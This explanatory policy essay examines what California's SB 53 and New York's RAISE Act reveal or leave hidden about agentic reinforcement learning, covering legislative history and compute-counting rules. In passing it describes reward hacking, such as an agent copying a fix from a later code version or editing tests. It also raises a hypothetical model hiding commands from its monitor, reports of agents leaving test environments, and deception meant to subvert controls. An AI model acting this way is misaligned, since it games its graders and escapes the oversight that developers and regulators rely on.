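# What the frontier AI transparency laws of California and New York reveal about agentic training

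## What agentic training is and what would count as evidence of it

Agentic reinforcement learning, or agentic training, teaches AI models to complete tasks by taking many steps with tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model works in a task environment, and a scoring rule rewards it for the outcome. Companies use this training to make models that write software, operate websites and do office work with little supervision. It is usually hard for outsiders to find out how much of it a particular model received. California and New York now require developers of the largest models to disclose some safety information. Neither state's law requires them to describe their training, but some of what they disclose is relevant to it.

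California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 has five channels of disclosure: a published safety framework, a published transparency report for each new model, reports of critical safety incidents to the state, confidential summaries of the risks from a developer's own use of its models, and protection for certain employees who disclose dangers. The RAISE Act also provides for frameworks, model reports and incident reports. *California's SB 53*, a guide by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, places the law's obligations at deployment, when a model is released to users. A few months before SB 53 passed,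 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had warned the state's governor of "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry.

### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it calculates the probability of each possible next token, or fragment of text. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, classes pre-training as a form of imitation. Developers commonly follow it with a second round of imitation, supervised fine-tuning,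 which uses a smaller set of examples that pair a request with a good response.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempt instead of copying an example, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the older use of this method on language models, the model answers one prompt, the answer is scored for human preference, and the episode ends. In agentic training, the model acts, sees the result, and acts again, sometimes hundreds of times. Some of its outputs are text for a reader, and others are commands that fetch information or change files. It sees only what its commands return, never the whole state of the environment.

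Agentic training also maximises the expected total reward over a whole sequence of steps, whereas training on single answers maximises the expected score of each answer. The total can include rewards for progress along the way, and *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, includes them in its definition of the method. In software tasks, a single score at the end is common.

### One turn of the loop

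Suppose a calendar program rejects 29 February even in leap years, and a developer wants to use this bug for training. The environment is a copy of the program's files on a sealed-off computer, plus the tools the model may use: a command line, an editor, and a command to submit the finished work. The task consists of a written bug report and a grader, here a set of tests that fail now and will pass once the bug is fixed. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, use "environment" and "task" roughly this way, but they warn that usage varies and that the line between the two is fuzzy.

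A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. The model reads the bug report, lists the files, opens one, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line, runs the program again and submits. The training system starts eight rollouts from the same point, and they diverge because the model picks each token partly at random. Three of the eight end with the tests passing and receive a reward of 1, while the other five receive 0.

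Then comes the update. A widely used family of algorithms compares each attempt with the rest of its group, by a quantity known as the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean is 3/8 (0.375) and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing attempt about −0.77. The algorithm shifts the weights so that the tokens the model wrote in the three passing attempts become somewhat more probable in their context, and those it wrote in the five failing attempts somewhat less. The calculation excludes text the tools returned, since the model did not write it.

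*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug-fixing system in which all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt as much as the line that fixed the bug. It can separate the steps that help from the steps that just happened to be there only over many tasks, so the loop repeats with new tasks and slightly different weights.

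Real training runs are more elaborate. Golubev and colleagues took ten attempts per task and subtracted a penalty from attempts that ran for too many steps. Their model initially solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. Imitating its own successful attempts raised this to about 20%, and the rest of the training raised it to 39%. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used eight attempts on each of 1,700 tasks, nearly 14,000 rollouts in all. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, but one that breaks a protected feature that worked before scores zero. They gave partial credit because, under pass-or-fail scoring, a group teaches the model nothing if all eight attempts fail or all eight pass. For a task that the model solves one time in ten, this happens to 43% of groups.

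Choices like these make up the training recipe, meaning the data, methods, environments, rewards and sequence of stages used to train a model. Open projects publish their recipes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for instance, identifies the public sources of its coding tasks, the files in each task, and the rule for scoring an attempt 1 or 0. Commercial developers have reasons to disclose less. Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential as one motive for building environments in-house.

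### Why it matters whether this training took place

Agentic training rewards a model for choosing the next step itself, many times in a row. A tool, as people who want AI kept to tools use the word, performs a bounded operation on request and leaves the next step to its user. Zhang and colleagues call reinforcement learning "the critical mechanism" for turning planning, memory and tool use into robust agentic behaviour. If they are right, a developer that trains a model this way has more or less decided to build an agent, whatever product it later sells. But their claim is the thesis of a survey that promotes the approach, not a measured result.

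People who fear a loss of human control also worry about the grader, because it checks the result and mostly ignores how the model reached it. Suppose that in one of the three successful attempts at the calendar bug, the model had found the corrected file in a later version of the code and copied it. That attempt's advantage would still be +1.29. This is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to it first among the qualities of a good environment. One of them described this same trick of looking up future versions. A process that strengthens whatever works can also strengthen methods that nobody wanted, and the incidents of 2026 in which agents left their test environments have made the worry less abstract.

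Agentic training is not harmful in itself. Mehta and colleagues compared their model's attempts before and after training, on tasks it had newly learned to solve, and found that the trained model was more careful with features that already worked. This is expected, since the reward drops to zero when those features break. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI and were testing its own tasks, so their finding should be read with some caution. Barber and Denain also report that models have become less prone to gaming their graders over the past year. An outsider who cares about safety would therefore want to know which environments and rewards a developer used, and knowing only whether it used agentic training would leave most of that unknown.

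### Four grades of evidence

A developer's document can bear on the question with very different force. Four grades cover the range, each shown here with an invented sentence.

1. The developer states that it used agentic reinforcement learning. "After pre-training, we trained the model by reinforcement learning on long software tasks, which it carried out with a terminal and a browser."
2. The developer describes environments, rewards or incidents from training. "During training the model began to edit the tests instead of the program, and we changed the scoring rule."
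3. The developer reports autonomous abilities from which a reader may infer such training. "In our evaluation the model worked for six hours without help and repaired eleven of twelve faults in unfamiliar code."
4. The developer is silent on the matter. "The model accepts text and images and is suitable for general professional use."

A document takes the grade of its strongest sentence. In one borderline case, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, credits the model to work "across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That wording could describe training on single answers as well as on long tasks, so it does not reach grade 1, even if the agentic reading is plausible for a model that OpenAI advertises for computer use.

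Grade 2 evidence is inconclusive too, because developers use environments to test finished models and to collect successful attempts for a later round of imitation, as well as to train by reinforcement. One seller of environments told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say which use its customers intended. Another interviewee guessed that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one, so a developer that mentions simulated offices is probably using them for agentic training, but the mention alone does not confirm it. A description of rewards, or of behaviour that changed during training, is stronger evidence.

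When no rule requires developers to describe their training, a developer's silence about agentic training is not evidence of whether it did any, because one that did a great deal of it and one that did none can publish the same page.

### Why reported abilities are weak evidence

A finished model's weights contain no record of the procedure that set them. A reader who infers agentic training from an ability has to assume that the ability would be rare without that training, but it can come from at least three other sources.

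Imitation is the clearest case. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent purely on recorded attempts by a stronger "teacher" model, without any reinforcement learning. It solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, and 54.2% when it could process more text at once. The agent that Golubev and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning reached 39% on the same benchmark, so anyone guessing from the scores which team had used reinforcement learning would probably have guessed wrong. The two teams worked at different times, so the comparison does not show which method is better. A teacher may also owe its own skill to reinforcement learning, and its student can then inherit habits from agentic training that the student's developer never ran.

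Earlier stages of training can also supply some of the ability. Plain pre-training is unlikely to supply all of it, because the usual text collections contain almost no records of agents at work, as Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. But developers now often add a middle stage that includes such records. In these NVIDIA researchers' mixture, a tenth of the material was recorded agent attempts, and much of the rest was code and its change history. The larger of their two models solved 74.3% of SWE-bench Verified after this stage and supervised fine-tuning, compared with 72.9% without the middle stage. Neither result involved a reinforcement learning stage after the fine-tuning. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) likewise found that a base model with an added agentic stage beat its ordinary counterpart with every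 set of fine-tuning examples tried, although the choice of examples still made a large difference.

The third source lies outside the model, in the harness: the software that assembles what the model reads, passes on its commands and decides what it gets to remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal harness and 98.6% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public version of the games once the harness kept its past reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The weights were the same throughout. (The post also contains a remark that the company trains its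 models to reason before they call tools and to keep that reasoning as they go on, which is closer to an answer about training than either score.)

How far this generalises is in dispute. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. They cite a model whose score on a coding benchmark rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when only the harness changed. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on research and development tasks, each in three harness settings, and found similar results and the same ranking every time. Perhaps the effect is large mainly where a harness lacks something the model needs. Even so, a reported score depends on both the model and the harness, and without a description of the harness a reader cannot tell how much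 each contributed.

Grade 3 still has a little value for the very best models. Any leading agent has probably been through agentic training. Shen and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning may be the only way forward where no stronger teacher exists to imitate, and Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. But a reader who knows the industry already believes this before opening the developer's document. A list of abilities strengthens that belief only slightly, and it doesn't describe the environments or rewards.

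## How duties tied to training fell away, 2024 to September 2025

SB 53 was California State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. His first, SB 1047 of 2024, would have put duties on developers before they began to train a model, and its early drafts would have forbidden some training altogether. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which passed in September 2025, requires nothing of developers before training starts.

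### What SB 1047 required before training

In its draft of 8 April 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models expected to perform as well. It required a developer, before training such a model, to determine whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability", allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. One such capability was the ability to cause $500 million of damage by autonomously doing things that would be crimes if a human did them.

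Because a model cannot be tested before it exists, the draft let a developer clear a planned model if it would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, and would be no more capable in general. The developer then certified its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not clear its model had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and send the Division a written safety protocol. It also could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, "or the covered model itself", could use the hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm.

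This would have given the state a dated document before many large training runs. But the certificate concerned what the model would be able to do, so a developer could have completed it without disclosing whether it would reward the model for long tasks with tools. The certificate might therefore have been little more than a forecast of grade 3 evidence about agentic training.

The duties then loosened in stages. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June made the determination an optional "limited duty exemption", and a developer needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model would not be hazardous. The draft kept the ban on starting risky training and added a requirement that the protocol address the possibility of a model being used to modify itself or create another model.

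Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed dropping the ban on training a dangerous model. Its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *SB 1047* (2024), sets out amendments under which the prohibition would apply only to using or releasing such a model. The amendments also abolished the exemption, which made the bill stricter because every covered model would carry the full set of duties. The committee summarised the new arrangement as good governance programmes before training and risk assessments after it. It called the requirements "not onerous" and stressed that the bill did not ban the creation of AI above any threshold of computing power.

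The final bill, which the California Legislature passed in late August, still required a developer to do three things before initial training: secure the model, be able to shut it down (including by stopping training), and adopt a written protocol with a testing procedure. The developer also had to publish the protocol with redactions and show the Attorney General the full text on request. The official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the bill no longer included the Frontier Model Division. A statement of compliance to the Attorney General had also replaced the certification under penalty of perjury. An independent auditor with access to unredacted material would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

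Two provisions of the final text came closer to covering agentic training than anything in the later law. The first required the protocol to describe in detail how the developer's tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that covered fine-tuning and giving the model access to tools. Agentic training usually follows pre-training, so a developer might well have had to discuss it there, although it could also have described its tests without mentioning the training. Under the second provision, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model, which on its face meant the pre-training duties applied again. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". It is arguable whether attempts that a model generates itself count as additional data,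 and because the bill was vetoed, no court or agency had to decide.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, and to keep records that the Attorney General could request. Those records would have been direct evidence that a customer planned a large training run, but would not have shown what kind of training it was. A company training in its own data centre would have had no supplier to make the assessment.

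### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition before the veto.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill dated 11 September 2025, quotes Newsom's veto message at length. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was deployed and whether it made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even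 the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said developers must adopt safety protocols.

The governor wanted rules to depend on where a system is deployed, which amounts to regulating use. Duties that apply before training fit poorly with that, though the extract contains no complaint about them as such. His first objection had less effect, since SB 53 kept the same computing-power threshold and applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It too covers only the largest models, and from fewer companies.

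### "Trust but verify"

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a group that would advise the state on what to do instead. In the group's final report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill but proposed principles under the motto "trust but verify". The state would trust companies to publish information about their own systems, and it would verify through outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events after release.

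Their executive summary gives four examples of where policy could improve transparency: data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before deployment, and downstream impacts. It does not single out training methods. Data acquisition is part of training, but knowing where a developer got its data would not normally reveal the tasks on which it trained an agent or what it rewarded. A developer that bought environments from outside suppliers might conceivably have listed them.

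The passages that the Assembly Committee drew from the body of the report concern risks, measures against them, and safety cases (a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough). According to the one passage that bears on the period before release, capable systems may learn to deceive and evade oversight in pursuit of their objectives, so oversight matters for internal testing as well as for public releases. This could be a reason to examine training, but the committee took it as a reason to require information about models that companies use internally. That requirement became one of the most contested parts of SB 53.

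### What changed in SB 53 during the summer of 2025

SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill and the amendments the committee wanted to add. By 5 September, the bill lacked much of what the analysis describes.

| Provision | July, with later committee additions | From 5 September |
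|---|---|---|
| Assessments of risk from internal use | The developer publishes them | The developer sends the state a confidential summary |
| Theft or alteration of model weights | Reportable in all cases | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test meant to elicit this | Reportable in all cases | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
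| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The change to internal-use assessments was probably the greatest loss to the public. Developers use their own models before releasing them, and the Assembly Committee noted that the most serious risks may emerge at that stage. A published assessment of whether an unreleased agent could get around its overseers might have described the agent's behaviour during development, which would be grade 2 evidence if the behaviour arose in training. The assessment might also have been short and uninformative. Both versions of the bill concerned the use of models, not their training, and allowed developers to redact trade secrets.

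Of the provisions in the July text, incident reporting came closest to covering training runs. Most failures in a training environment injure nobody, so a requirement of death or injury excludes nearly all of them, but the deception category could cover some. Suppose that during agentic training a model learned to hide some of its commands from the software that monitored it. Because a training run is not a test designed to elicit deception, the July text would have required the developer to report this within 15 days, and the state would have learned something about how training had shaped the model's behaviour. Under the September text, the developer has to report the episode only if it also concludes that the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Ordinary reward hacking, such as copying the answer from a later version of a program, would probably not have been reportable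 under either text, because it need not involve deceiving the developer.

The narrower rule on stolen weights hardly affects what anyone learns about training, since a report of stolen weights does not explain how the developer made them. The change still has a drawback, because a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away, according to Woodside, a machine learning expert at the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, who spoke to the San Francisco Public Press.

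The Assembly Committee pointed out that removing contractors from the whistleblower protections would leave outside testers and auditors unprotected. The narrower coverage of employees may matter more for agentic training. The July text protected any employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. By September, the bill protected only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who designs rewards for an agent knows a great deal about its training but may have no such responsibility. Even the July text, though, protected employees only for disclosing a danger or a breach of the law, so it would not have covered someone who merely revealed a training recipe.

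According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an outside auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and the Attorney General would have received a high-level summary exempt from public records requests. The auditor would have had to examine training only if the protocol contained promises about it. The digests also show that legislators deleted the audit requirement one version before the rewrite of 5 September.

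The lower penalty made withholding information cheaper, though it did not directly reduce what companies had to disclose. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

Some smaller changes of wording followed the same pattern. The July wording required a developer to describe its testing and safeguards "in specific detail" and to publish the steps taken to address any risk it found, which could have included retraining the model. The September wording required it to describe how it "approaches" these matters and to summarise its assessments.

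### The arguments over stronger duties

Both sides appealed to the uncertainty of the evidence. Newsom saw it as a reason to wait until regulation had a better empirical basis. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee presented his view alongside that of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if AI abilities improve suddenly. Woodside answered, in his interview with the San Francisco Public Press, that transparency rules produce the evidence that later rules need. This is a good argument for disclosure rules but a weaker one for the April 2024 ban on risky training, which required developers to act on predictions about models they had not yet built.

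Supporters of verification pointed to the companies' incentives. In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter saying that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The Assembly Committee quoted the letter at the head of its SB 1047 analysis. A year later Bommasani and colleagues cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. The best argument for the audits dropped from SB 53 is that, if companies do conceal things, a document they write about themselves and no outsider checks is a weak remedy.

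Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly. In its letter to the Assembly Committee, it welcomed disclosure rules instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It argued that the bill would formalise what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others already did, and would keep competition from weakening those practices. This is a reasonable case for a legal minimum, but it also implies that the bill would make these companies disclose little that they were not already publishing.

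Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Much of their letter to the Assembly Committee was about confidentiality. They wanted the bill to exempt trade secrets from disclosure entirely, rather than require a justification for each redaction, and they feared that criminals or foreign states might steal the summaries of internal risk from the state's computers. They cited Bommasani and colleagues as warning against this level of disclosure. But the passage they quoted recommends care before specific vulnerabilities become widely known, which is a weak argument against a confidential summary. The risk of theft is a more serious objection, and it would be stronger against a state archive of training recipes.

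SB 1047 would have let companies redact trade secrets from the public copy while allowing the Attorney General to read the original. SB 53 as passed requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years but, as the San Francisco Public Press reported, gives the government no authority to review the redactions. New York's original bill, then awaiting the governor's decision, provided for government access to the unredacted text.

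The business groups also complained of the burden. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, asked for 60 days to correct violations, and said that companies might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. They objected to the whistleblower rules on the grounds that people in research and development try new things and may disagree about which actions are risky. This is true, and it describes agentic training fairly well. But someone who wants early warning could see it as a reason for the rules, because if insiders disagree about a risk, the state has more reason to hear from them before anyone is hurt. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, made a related argument to the San Francisco Public Press about stolen weights, which she regarded as a warning sign of the injuries that must occur before SB 53 requires a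 report.

It is not possible to say which argument led to which cut. Wiener's spokesman told the newspaper that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits and why, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on 12 September 2025, the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

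### Whether anyone proposed disclosing training methods

Apparently nobody proposed requiring developers to state whether they used reinforcement learning, in what environments, or with what rewards. The developer duties in the 2024 drafts of SB 1047 concern predicted abilities, security, shutdown, testing and safeguards. Those in the July and September versions of SB 53 concern risk assessments, safeguards, incidents and internal use. None of them includes this requirement. Anthropic did not ask for it in its letter of support, and the business groups did not object to it in their letter, presumably because it had not been proposed.

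In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee illustrated for legislators the connection between reinforcement learning and loss of control with a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game and found that it could score more points by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning the race. The committee also wrote that the bill would give some insight into the processes "from initial training of a foundation model all the way to post deployment". This overstates what the bill would reveal about training. The bill covers dangers that may arise from developing a model, but a developer can assess and report on those without describing how it trained the model.

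A separate California law already required developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data by January 2026, according to the digest in CalMatters. Under that law, a developer could describe its collections of text and images without saying what it counts as data in agentic training, where the model produces much of the material itself.

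## What SB 53 asks developers to publish, September 2025

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, uses the words "reinforcement learning" once, in a rule for counting computing power. Otherwise, its chapter on frontier AI mentions training only in definitions and in an instruction to the state department that reviews those definitions. The section on what developers must publish does not mention training. So a company's training largely determines whether the law applies to it, but has very little effect on what it must disclose.

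### Who and what the law covers

A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, is general in its output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. An operation is one basic calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication (JOLT Digest, 2026).

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. The definition counts computing power that the developer "intends to use", so a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a large planned run. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts placed only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major companies to cross it soon.

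Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore qualify through its parent company's revenue.

These companies have to assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through its development, storage, use or deployment, contributes materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

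- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm involving a model and other software if the model did not contribute materially to it. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

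Two of the three kinds of conduct involve a model acting on its own, so a serious assessment has to consider what the model can do over many unsupervised steps. The law is therefore likely to produce grade 3 evidence (reported autonomous abilities) as a by-product. The definition also includes risks from "development", so a danger that arises during training can qualify if it is large enough.

### Counting reinforcement learning towards the threshold

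Developers must count compute from the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the 10^26 threshold.

Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on agentic training, then releases the model:

7 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25

The total is below the line, so this is not a frontier model. Six months later the developer decides to train it further on longer tasks, and spends another 2 × 10^25 operations:

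9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The model is now a frontier model only because agentic training raised its total training compute above the law's threshold. If the developer had planned both rounds from the start, it would already have been a frontier developer when pre-training began.

Reinforcement learning makes up 22% of the total after the first round and 36% after the second. Such shares would have been unusual not long ago. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, roughly estimates that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 took about 1% as much computing as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, the study cites an estimate that about 20% of the budget went to the stages after pre-training. As developers use more computing in those stages, the reinforcement learning clause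 will more often determine which models count as frontier models.

The developer does this calculation itself and does not have to publish the total, or the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning, or send either figure to the state. In the European Union, a company must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes that law's threshold of 10^25 operations. A published transparency report suggests that a model's total exceeded 10^26 but doesn't prove it, because companies also publish reports on smaller models voluntarily. Even a total above 10^26 wouldn't show how much reinforcement learning the developer used, because a model could reach 1.1 × 10^26 by pre-training alone.

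By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which they usually can't do at present. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Legislature would have to adopt any change.

### Whether rollouts count

Reinforcement learning uses computing power mainly to generate rollouts and to update the model's weights based on them. SB 53 counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning but does not specify whether that includes generating rollouts.

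A common approximation puts the cost of generating text at 2 operations per weight for each token, and the cost of an update at 6. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses it to estimate the computing for a reinforcement learning stage:

C = 2NT (rollouts) + 6NT (updates) = 8NT

Here N is the number of weights and T the number of tokens in the rollouts. Some methods also run the rollouts through a second model for reference, which adds another 2NT.

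By this formula, rollouts take a quarter of the computing. If the 4 × 10^25 operations in the invented example include rollouts, then 1 × 10^25 of them were for rollouts. Leaving those out reduces the total to 7 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25, or exactly 10^26. The law covers only models above 10^26 operations, so it would not cover this developer's model if the developer left out the rollouts.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) report in *Divergent Paths* that agents' rollouts often run from 10 to more than 100 turns. They built a program that predicts early whether a rollout will succeed. When they trained customer-service agents, stopping rollouts once the program could predict their outcome cut the training operations by up to 47.3%. The formula's one-quarter share for rollouts is only an approximation. If rollouts took half of the reinforcement learning operations in the invented example and the developer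 left them out, its total would be 9 × 10^25, clearly below the 10^26 threshold.

Researchers count training compute in different ways. *Planner-R1* (2025), another paper on training agents, includes only the updates in its compute figure, partly because its software did not report the compute used for rollouts. According to the paper, rollouts and updates typically use compute of the same order of magnitude, with the exact ratio depending on factors such as response length and the number of attempts.

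The statute is probably better read as including rollouts, because it counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which cannot take place without them, and provides that courts should interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer could argue that rollouts don't count because generating text is what a finished model does for its users, and only computing that changes the weights is training. No court or agency had settled the matter when the law passed.

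The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more explicit. Under them, companies should generally count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the company discards, so if it makes 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. That passage does not mention rollouts, but the same reasoning easily applies to them, since many rollouts teach the model nothing (for instance, when every attempt in a group fails). The Commission excludes computing for evaluations and for training separate reward models, and it accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error.

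Erben and colleagues would count any computing that produces training material dependent on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so leaving out the games would have omitted nearly all of the computing. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) likewise recommends counting all the computing a developer uses to develop the final system, to close loopholes.

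Two other gaps affect companies that build agents from someone else's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company that fine-tunes a freely available model must count the computing power another company used to pre-train it. He thinks the statute seems to require this, but the original developer may never have disclosed the figure. One argument against his reading is that the statute's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If only a company's own computing counts, it could do a lot of agentic training on another developer's model and stay outside the law.

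The other gap is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Curl suggests that California may need to count the computing used to train the larger model as well, because otherwise a company could train a large agent, copy its abilities into a smaller one, and release only the copy. The European Commission does not require companies to count the larger model's computing.

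### The ten subjects of the framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer approaches the following:

1. incorporating national, international and industry standards;
2. defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
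3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has modified a model enough to owe the public a new report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft;
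8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A developer can address all ten items without revealing how it trains its models, though it could describe its training under some of them. Under the third, for example, it might explain that it retrains a model that fails a safety test.

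The second subject is capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. A developer might decide that a model is dangerous once it can break into a well-defended company network without help, and test for this by having the model attack a simulated network. Readers of the framework would then learn what the developer worries about and roughly how it measures that ability. The developer does not have to explain how a model that passes the threshold acquired the ability.

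An earlier version of the bill, amended by a California Assembly committee, would have required developers to put capability thresholds in their transparency reports too, disclose when a model exceeded them, and document any mitigations they took in response. The enacted text requires large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments, which may well show that a model passed a threshold, but does not separately require them to disclose this.

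The fourth subject extends the framework to models that the public has never seen. The law does not define "extensively", so each company has to decide whether, say, 200 engineers using a new coding agent is enough. It also does not define "use", so it is unclear whether a model that produces millions of rollouts during training is in use. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, which suggests that a training run on its own is not internal use. If so, the fourth and tenth subjects cover an agent that writes the company's code or builds environments for its successor, but not an agent that the company is still training.

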